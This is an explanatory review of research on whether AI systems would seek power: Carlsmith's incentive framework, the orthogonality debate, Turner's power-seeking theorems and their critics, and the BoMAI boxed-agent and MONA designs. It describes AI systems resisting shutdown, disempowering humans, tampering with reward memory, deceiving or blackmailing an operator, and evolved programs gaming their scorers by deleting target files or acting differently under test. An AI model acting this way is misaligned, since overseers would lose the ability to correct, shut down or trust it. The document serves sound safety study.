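An AI that hasn't considered a rogue option might either reject it or take it if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts an employee who never thinks of embezzling, and would reject the idea, with a guiltless sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbor but hasn't thought of it. If an AI resembles the sociopath, safety depends on a very capable system continuing to overlook something that would serve its goals.

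Carlsmith's 2021 report describes an AI system that has both a broad world model and strong optimization but doesn't pursue a catastrophic strategy. The system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objective makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. It plans strategically, but it never considers hacking into more computers or resisting the people who want to take the grid away from it. Town B suffers, but the system doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. Training could conceivably produce such a system by discouraging thoughts of power-seeking. Carlsmith suspects that this would be delicate, since the system would have to keep passing over options that it could identify with its world model.

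### Whether going rogue is worthwhile

An agent that meets every condition in the table may still have no good reason to go rogue. Carlsmith uses four factors to compare the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. Satisfaction is how much the agent likes the best alternative. Ambition is how much it values the power it would gain. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

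His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50-50 chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to leave the country and live under a false identity. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary, and her ambition depends on how much she wants $10 million under those conditions. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Her failure aversion is mostly about getting caught, since a hack that didn't work might have few consequences for her.

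Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI calculates expected values, but a simple version of his framework shows how the factors interact. Let p be the chance of success, and write A, I, F and S for ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Going rogue is then the better choice when

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Suppose the employee's values are A = 60 for a successful theft, F = 40 for the harm of a failed one, I = 5 for her inhibition against stealing and S = 10 for keeping her job. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of success, stealing is worth 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, which is less than 10, so she keeps her job. If she thinks her chance is 60%, stealing is worth 36 − 16 − 5 = 15, and she steals. If her inhibition were 15 instead of 5, stealing at a 60% chance would be worth only 5, and she would keep her job.

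A broader world model and a stronger search can shift this comparison in either direction. They help an agent find rogue plans that are more likely to succeed, but they also help it find better legitimate plans, which raises S. An agent with a more accurate model may also realize that a plan it would otherwise have given a 60% chance of success has almost none.

Carlsmith thinks that classic discussions of AI risk could skip these details because they imagined a superintelligent system able to take over the world easily and in many ways. Failure aversion hardly matters when success is nearly certain, and a system with many routes can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. In the formula, p goes to 1 and I to roughly 0, leaving only A > S, so the system goes rogue if it values having taken over even slightly more than its best alternative. Without that advantage, Carlsmith finds the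 incentive step much less clear, and he says that his own 2021 report somewhat neglected it. Thorstad's objections to arguments from power-seeking also concern the move from an incentive to actual behavior.

### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. They think an AI would need general intelligence, like the human kind but greater,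 to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis is credible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon don't think instrumental intelligence alone would make a system an existential risk. A chess program, for example, can't step outside the game, which they call its frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous AI would have to be more like the general, but that it could then also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

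Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Under the risk argument, it could apparently realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

Their point about frames supports the part of the joint claim about breadth, since it implies that strong search in a narrow frame does not produce a strategy for taking over the world. Their point about reflection raises the possibility that a broad enough understanding would make a strong optimizer less dangerous by leading it to revise its goal. If so, breadth might be necessary for a catastrophic strategy and also tend to prevent one.

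Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. A superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. He allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal.

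He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then an AI that cares only about winning will correctly judge that killing all humans has no negative utility, as long as the number of wins stays the same.

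Häggström's reply weakens the idea that broad understanding would make a strong optimizer safe. It doesn't show that a narrow system could be dangerous, because his paperclip maximizer is superintelligent and can think about anything humans can. Calling its intelligence instrumental doesn't make its world model narrow. Both papers quote the AI researchers Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which already combines optimization with breadth. Two people can therefore agree that a danger comes from "instrumental intelligence" and still disagree about whether narrow systems are dangerous.

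Häggström acknowledges that the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he gives it some probability. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* responds to the last condition. Philosophers who think that moral judgment necessarily motivates can accept that someone could write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well, but they say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgments. A superintelligence could likewise declare killing wrong and then kill everyone, whether or not its judgment counted as genuine.

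Häggström's claim that an AI would usually keep its goal is also open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. Their argument concerns what rationality requires, so it leaves open whether a particular AI would change its goal, or change it to something better for us.

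*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and it therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. But AI developers choose what their systems get rewarded for. Dung points out that reinforcement learning, which trains systems through reward, can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward, even a pointless one such as a video-game score that it collects by moving in circles. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. If such training could not, building a system with a broad enough world model to be dangerous would also limit the goals it could end up with, though not necessarily to harmless ones.

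Müller and Cannon still worry about narrower systems, granting that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. This is compatible with the joint claim if the damage comes from an accident or a human's plan, because the joint claim is about strategies that the AI system itself follows.

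## How the number of available options affects instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers "a wide range" of final goals, but he doesn't say what share. This matters for the joint claim because, if the share of goals that favor seeking power grows with the number of outcomes a system can bring about, a narrow system has a weaker incentive to seek power than a broad one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) works out how this share depends on the available options, for idealized agents that always choose perfectly.

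### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of choices that unfold over time. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the next state, either for certain or with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent collects by following it, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest value. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much, so a higher γ gives the agent a longer horizon.

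Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value from a state measures how well an agent starting there can do by one reward function, so they average it over many reward functions:

Power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − r)

Here V is the optimal value from the state and r is the state's reward. The formula subtracts r because the agent cannot control which state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

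Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a dead end the agent collects the same reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, it picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With N states to settle in, the average is N/(N + 1). Power therefore levels off as N grows, since an agent with 99 options already expects a reward of 0.99, whereas empowerment, the measure of control described earlier, would be log2(N) bits and keep growing.

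### An agent that can shut down

The simplest case has an agent that can either shut down, which is one end state that it can never leave, or stay on and settle in any of N other end states. Each of the N + 1 end states gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows the rewards, cares only about where it ends up, and picks the best. Since nothing sets the end states apart before the draw, each has a chance of 1/(N + 1) of getting the highest reward. The agent shuts down only if shutdown is the winner, so it stays on with probability

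N/(N + 1)

The probability that at least one of N alternatives has a higher reward than shutdown is 50% for N = 1, 75% for N = 3 and 99% for N = 99. The agent does not dislike shutdown itself, since the reward for shutdown comes from the same distribution as the rewards for the alternatives. With 99 alternatives, at least one usually has a higher reward.

Turner and colleagues also define "most reward functions" without choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so two-thirds of the assignments favor staying alive, which is N/(N + 1) for N = 2. Any three different numbers give the same result. In the full game,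 Pac-Man can reach thousands of final situations by avoiding the nearest ghost, and only one by running into it.

The horizon changes these figures. Suppose an agent that stays on must first spend one step in a corridor, where it collects a reward, before reaching one of the N end states. If all rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent stays on with probability (1 − γ)/2 + γN/(N + 1).

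| Discount rate γ | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| Close to 1 | 50% | 75% | 99% |

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the immediate rewards of shutting down and entering the corridor, so it is equally likely to do either, no matter how many end states lie beyond the corridor. Extra options produce convergence only if the agent's horizon is long enough to include them.

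The most powerful state is not always the best move for the largest share of reward functions. In one of the paper's small examples, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is better for two-thirds of random reward functions, because going through the more powerful one is usually a detour.

### Choosing by end states

Real systems don't choose perfectly, but the result also holds for an agent that considers only some of its options. Suppose the agent looks at k of the N + 1 end states, picked at random, and chooses the best. Shutdown is in the sample with probability k/(N + 1) and, if it is, has a 1/k chance of being the best. The agent therefore shuts down with probability 1/(N + 1) and again stays on with probability N/(N + 1). With N = 3 and k = 2, shutdown is in the sample half the time and is the best option in half of those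 cases, so the agent stays on 75% of the time.

The k cancels, so in this model making the agent a weaker optimizer does not make it easier to switch off. An agent that examines ten end states has the same average tendency to stay on as one that examines a thousand, even though their optimization strengths differ by more than 6 bits. However, k does affect how closely the choice follows the rewards. If N = 99 and shutdown has the highest reward, a perfect chooser always shuts down, an agent that samples ten end states shuts down 10% of the time, and one that picks an end state at random shuts down 1% of the time.

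Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version. They consider any decision rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, reshuffling the setting leads to the second. If n different reshufflings always do this, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. Agents that sample a few outcomes and keep the best satisfy this condition, as do agents that accept any outcome that is good enough. Even an agent that seeks the lowest reward does, since most ways of assigning rewards give the lowest to something other than death. A rule that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost does not, because no setting changes what it does.

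The agent also has to choose actions by the end states they lead to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only move that doesn't kill the player. An agent that assigns a random reward to each move and takes the highest will climb down one time in five, so it usually dies. An agent that assigns rewards to later situations instead will usually climb down, since nearly all of them are reached that way.

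The cancellation of k is easy to overinterpret, because the model assumes the agent can reach any end state it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Reaching the destination takes skill, and much of the optimization goes into that skill. DQN, an early learning algorithm from DeepMind, never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no assignment of rewards to the game's treasures could have made it prefer the other rooms. If an algorithm that can explore a few rooms further stays near the start because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards sends it out to fetch a sword. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli attributed the harmlessness of existing agents to their inability to learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

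An agent's knowledge limits its options in a similar way. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket it is. Turner and colleagues give an example with five end states, two of which are each reached by a single action among an astronomical number of others. An agent that hasn't found those two chooses among three end states. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power is 3/4, compared with 5/6 for an agent that knows the whole environment.

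N is the number of end states that a system can find, reach and choose between. A broader world model or action space raises N. Stronger optimization can also raise it by making the system or its training process better at reaching distant outcomes.

### What a narrow action space does

Instrumental convergence still occurs in narrow domains. A strategy-game program will tend to gather gold and territory under most ways of scoring the final position, because having them lets a player reach more final positions. The hide-and-seek agents that learned to lock away ramps fit this pattern.

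The theorems establish this pattern only for the end states in the model. If a program's states are positions in a game, they don't include being unplugged or owning a second computer, so no assignment of rewards to those positions can make the program prefer or avoid either, whatever N is. A Go program may have more possible final positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so N/(N + 1) is practically 100%, but it measures only the tendency to stay in a game that has many possible endings. If an engineer lets a chess engine choose how many processors to use, the end states now include different amounts of computing power, though still nothing about the engineer, and the engine may well take more processors.

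Having few actions at each step doesn't necessarily make N small. A system that can only answer yes or no has two actions, but there are 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of 20 answers. If the answers approve loans or open valves, each sequence could lead to a different state of the world. The system could have a very large N if it modeled those states and chose its answers based on them. We can therefore infer little about convergence from the number of actions at each step unless we also know the horizon and which outcomes affect the choice.

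An outcome that a system doesn't model can still influence it through training. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Their theorems can therefore apply to a system that doesn't represent the end states, as long as the relevant behavior occurs in training.

### When one option gives more power than another

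The off-switch example is easy because one option leads to a single end state and the other leads to many. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney studies these more general choices with decision trees that end in a finite set of outcomes. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and draws its utility function at random without favoring any outcome. Earlier theorems assumed much more about the situation. For example, one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumes the agent distributes resources among separate regions that produce new resources according to fixed rules.

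In Tarsney's framework, an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one branch of a decision tree offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take the branch with the larger set, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to do so. Survival roughly fits the weaker condition, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it.

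Often neither branch includes all of the other's options, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can then predict what a random agent will tend to do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 from the first branch and 3/12 from the second. Each agent can reasonably be said to choose the branch with more power, so we can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent we have.

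The result predicts more when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Every expected-utility maximizer ranks absolute power at least as high as any other position, and finds nearly absolute power almost as attractive. An agent that already expects an excellent outcome might still decline to run a large risk for it. In a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying for it would mean giving up a lot, Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little. Breadth therefore also matters because only a system with enormous reach could face the choices for which the prediction is strongest.

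Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more skeptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two acts, her desires are as likely to favor one as the other. Suppose she must choose between shutting down and staying on, and if she stays on, chance picks one of the 99 other end states for her. She then stays on only half the time. She would stay on 99% of the time only if she could choose among the 99 herself.

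Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to prefer acts that give her more choices later, and to preserve her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the third. The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages are less likely to be extreme. The effect can be small. If Sia has one act with a certain outcome and two 50-50 gambles, all with different possible outcomes, and her desires follow a normal distribution, she picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time instead of a third.

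Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources, though these can sometimes coincide with having more choices. More choices can also have costs, such as the time spent considering them or the resentment of others. And something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try, because it would take time and he might fail. If the only goal of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources would only make you wait longer. People often reply that such costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so people who say this are already assuming something about Sia's desires.

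### From staying on to taking over

For N = 99, the figure of 99% covers every end state in which the agent stays on. Suppose that 5 of the 99 involve disempowering humanity and that the agent can reach the rest without conflict. Then only 5% of random goals favor disempowering humanity. But if the agent can stay on only by overpowering people who would otherwise switch it off, all 99 require conflict, and 99% of random goals favor disempowering humanity. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how people and the agent interact.

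Turner and colleagues warn that designers may be unable to deactivate a misbehaving agent. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad objects that the argument depends mostly on this conjecture, because the theorems, like the informal arguments, don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree just because it is useful. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent that was already trying to disempower people harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the agent would start trying. Power as the theorems define it is also compatible with any goal, including saving the whales. He also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

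Tarsney likewise notes that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. A system whose goal conflicts with ours meets that condition, but the theorems don't show that a system will have such a goal.

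Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in different ways. If there are 9,801 of these dream states and 99 others, an agent with random rewards enters Dreamland 99% of the time. A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then designers can solve the problem with a simple trick. Or a defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this plausible, but then counting states is no longer a way to predict what the agent will do.

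The same doubt applies to the states in which the agent stays on, because the formula treats their rewards as independent. If an agent valued all 99 equally, they would amount to one option, and the agent would stay on only half the time. N should therefore count only differences that matter to the agent, but the theorems give no way to identify them, so the 99% figure should not be read as a forecast. This objection seems to me to weaken the exact percentages more than the general idea, since agents with different goals have different uses for a future in which they are running.

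Thorstad also questions whether swapping rewards is relevant to an actual agent. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swaps that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if training has taught an AI system to accept shutdown, the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it resist doesn't show that it has that goal by luck. He thinks the moral understanding of language models is one reason to doubt that such rearrangements happen easily.

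Turner and colleagues had already granted that designers don't choose rewards at random, though they thought it might be hard to find rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended goal. If training succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent with a random goal, then with N = 99 the agent avoids shutdown against its designers' wishes in 5% × 99%, or 4.95%, of cases. Raising N to 999 increases this only to 4.995%. Once there are many options, training's failure rate matters far more than how many there are. A small failure rate may still be alarming if one failure is catastrophic. Tarsney says that even a 50-50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

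### How a system selects plans

Some people who worry about AI make the stronger claim that the danger lies in the plans themselves. They think that carrying out a random plan from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious feat of technology would very probably kill everyone, almost regardless of how the AI thinks. Turner has since argued against this. He distinguishes the claim, which is about what most successful plans involve, from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals favor. He argues that both depend on assumptions about how the AI selects plans.

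He compares the situation to a hallway with a room of apples behind a one-way door at one end and a room of bananas behind another at the other end. Anyone with only a few minutes to spend has to choose one fruit, but which door they take depends on the person. In the same way, the world determines how much success an AI gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. Suppose the best plan that involves deceiving people has a 90% chance of success, and the best honest plan has an 80% chance. A system that always takes the plan most likely to succeed will deceive, while one that discards dishonest plans before comparing the rest will take the honest plan and succeed slightly less often. Both systems have the same plans available but use different selection rules. Picking a successful plan at random is also a selection rule, and a rather unusual one.

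A defender can reply that the proportion of dangerous plans is still informative. If you close a door between two containers of gas, you can expect roughly half the particles on each side, because nearly all arrangements are like that. A device could in principle open and shut the door fast enough to collect most of the particles on one side, but nobody does this by accident. If AI developers have as little control over the safety of the plans they select as someone closing the door has over the particles, counting plans may predict the result fairly well.

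Training exerts some control over a system's behavior by rewarding some actions and penalizing others. Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. This prediction depends on a large number of options and strong optimization, but also on what the optimization leaves out. A developer who rewards only success gives the system no reason to prefer an honest plan with an 80% chance of success over a dishonest plan with a higher chance.

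## Strong search with a narrow model or few actions

A selection process that rewards only success can favor harmful means even if nothing in the resulting system represents the harm. Researchers in digital evolution often see this when they breed computer programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best. Their experience is some of the most direct evidence for the narrow-search claim that strong optimization is enough without breadth.

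### Search without foresight

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, recounts a 1997 competition in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board, with five in a row needed to win. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One was a neural network produced by digital evolution, which took in the board and gave the coordinates of its next move, and those coordinates could be enormous. Networks that immediately claimed a very distant square won many matches because the opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Evolution therefore kept these networks.

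The network's input described the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. Its action space was also narrow, since it could only name a square. The Utrecht blog post on basic AI drives argued that a chess program can't have strategies outside its search space. The evolved player never left its search space, yet one of its moves had an effect outside the game, which was to crash another program.

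The network didn't compare plans, so in one sense it had no strategy. But evolution selected the distant move because it won matches by disabling opponents, and in that sense the move was a strategy, though a harmless one. Finding it took little optimization, because almost any sufficiently distant square would have worked.

Another anecdote describes something closer to tampering with an overseer. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate by how closely its output matched target text stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. The researchers investigated the sudden perfect scores and found that the programs were still broken. The candidates could delete files, so their action space was fairly wide, but none needed a model of what the files were for. The collection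 also includes digital organisms that behaved differently when they were being tested.

Researchers passed on these anecdotes because they were surprising, so we can't infer from them how often such behavior occurs. In every case, the behavior also appeared during selection, when someone could still examine the results and start again. With GenProg, changing the score or forbidding certain behavior eventually produced working programs.

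*General agents contain world models* showed that broadly competent agents must have learned to predict their environment. It also proved a theorem about agents with the shortest possible horizon, which helps to explain why selection can work without a model when success comes quickly. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal that its next action settles, someone watching its choices can't put any useful limit on how likely each action is to lead to each state. The agent needs to pick the best action, but it doesn't need to know how well that action works or what happens afterward.

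### Pathogens

Natural selection has produced organisms whose behavior looks strategic, though it has no model of anything and no explicit score to maximize. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness, for example, evades the immune system without containing any representation of it. The parasite carries genes for hundreds of versions of its outer coat. When a patient's immune system learns to attack the most common version, the few parasites that have switched to another survive, and their descendants take over until the immune system learns to attack that version too.

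Pathogens have also done far more harm than any AI system, with smallpox killing roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. If "selected" includes selection by evolution, a pathogen that spread because it evaded its hosts' defenses, and that killed a large part of humanity, would be a counterexample to the joint claim. A defender of the claim can reply that a catastrophic strategy has to be one that the system itself chooses. On that reading, pathogens show that optimization without a model can have catastrophic effects, but not that it can produce a catastrophic strategy.

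The choice of definition matters less than what a pathogen can do when people change their defenses. Suppose one bacterium in 10^8 carries a mutation that defeats a certain drug. An infection of 10^10 bacteria then contains about 100 resistant ones, which multiply once the drug has killed the rest. If doctors give two drugs at once, and defeating each takes a separate, equally rare mutation, only one bacterium in 10^16 carries both, so the infection probably contains none. A population of that size can supply about 33 bits of selection, and surviving both drugs takes about 53. If doctors give the drugs one after the other, the bacteria need only about 27 bits each time.

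A planner that understood medicine could prepare for both drugs before meeting either. Evolution can't do this, because it keeps only what has already worked. Centuries of circulation did not prepare smallpox for vaccination, which eradicated it by 1980. Search without a model is therefore most dangerous when partial successes bring an advantage and failures do little to set back the search. Bacteria meet these conditions, and so does an AI system in training that can try millions of variations, but a single attempt at a sudden takeover would not.

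### A broad model in a sealed room

The second version of the narrow-search claim concerns systems that know a great deal but can do very little. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They proved that, under certain assumptions, it eventually becomes at least as good as a human at earning reward and has no incentive to gain power in the outside world.

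BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and every remaining reward is 0. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode only, as predicted by the world model it considers most probable. In some early episodes a human mentor chooses the text instead, so that BoMAI can learn from the results, but the chance of this falls toward zero.

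Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.8 per step, for a total of 80. BoMAI could instead spend the first ten steps persuading the operator to leave and rig the computer so that every later reward is 1. This plan earns only 10 × 0.8 = 8 in the current episode, so BoMAI prefers honest work. Now suppose an otherwise identical agent also counts reward from the next ten episodes. Honest work earns 11 × 80 = 880, and the rigging plan earns 8 + 10 × 100 = 1,008. This agent would try to get the computer rigged, even though it is in the same room and can only print text.

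So the short horizon is the main limit on the agent's reach here. A text channel to a person who will later leave the room is enough to give a long-horizon agent with a good model of people a very large reach. This doesn't threaten the joint claim, because such an agent has a broad world model despite its narrow action space.

BoMAI's guarantee depends on several assumptions, the first being that the true environment is among the world models it considers. Since nobody can write down the true environment, Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI consider an enormous class of models, such as all computable ones, which means simulating the whole world alongside many alternatives. They call the design "not remotely tractable". A practical version would have to replace this class with something like a neural network, which may not be able to represent the true environment, so the proof would no longer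 apply.

The second assumption concerns a subtler problem, which is that BoMAI might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. The two beliefs fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, but the first gives BoMAI a reason to get someone to tamper with it later. To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues penalize a world model for the memory it needs while predicting what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 as much weight. The room has a limited number of possible states, so a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that also tracks the effects of BoMAI's text outside.

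The proof assumes that this is always true of sufficiently accurate models. The assumption could fail if a model saved memory by representing the room slightly less accurately and used some of that memory to model the outside roughly. Requiring extreme accuracy leaves little scope for this, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove that it rules it out. As evidence, they compared the sizes of ten small simulated tasks with the size of the smallest neural network that did better than most on each. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks, but two tasks of equal size needed networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. They present this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and say they have not settled it.

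The third assumption is that nobody has tampered with the computer. If somebody altered the stored rewards even once, BoMAI would have evidence for the belief that the memory penalty is supposed to suppress. The fourth is that information can't leave the room. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure rises. The operator types by blocking laser beams. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this design. But people who buy AI agents usually want them to send messages and use the internet, and even one such connection would let information out.

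Even if all four assumptions hold, the proof shows only that BoMAI is safe from some unspecified episode onward. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger before then is small, because BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what BoMAI does to the operator. A convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one, so BoMAI has an incentive to deceive. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can check the answers afterward and come back better informed. They take blackmail more seriously, because BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterward. But they argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could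 defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left. This reply works if the operator knows he is under threat. But BoMAI might also persuade him of a harmful idea because agreeing with it made him generous with rewards. He might then go home and spread the idea, even though BoMAI had persuaded him only to get the reward.

*MONA* (2025) describes a more practical method that keeps the short horizon but doesn't need the room. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains on each action's own reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be in the long run. If a coding agent wrote deliberately weak tests and then passed them with bad code, ordinary training would reinforce the weak tests because of the later success, while MONA would reinforce them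 only if the overseer thought they were a good idea at the time. The protection depends on the overseer's judgment, and a single long or far-reaching step is hard to judge.

### Narrow outputs with wide effects

The third version of the claim concerns systems that produce one kind of output but can affect a great many people. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the staff of two US regulators, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

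The program set its sales each minute at nine percent of the previous minute's trading volume, so its sales would grow from one minute to the next if each contract it sold led to more than about eleven trades within the minute. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash this program caused.

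The selling program modeled almost nothing about the world and could take only one kind of action, yet it helped disrupt the entire US stock market. It is weak evidence for the narrow-search claim, though, because it hardly searched. It followed a fixed rule that nobody had chosen for its ability to crash prices, and it did no lasting harm.

Molecule generators search for chemical structures and rank them by predicted properties, which helps drug researchers decide what to make. They model only some chemistry, and their output is a list. A malicious user could use one to look for harmful compounds, which could in principle hurt many people. But someone has to choose that objective and then make and use the substance, so the strategy comes from people, not the program. The risk of misuse is serious even though the program doesn't need to model people.

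In November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice cryptography, encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the main result, a theoretical attack that would run on a quantum computer. The task was narrow and the output was mathematics, but governments and companies are now adopting these methods, so a practical attack would have had very wide effects.

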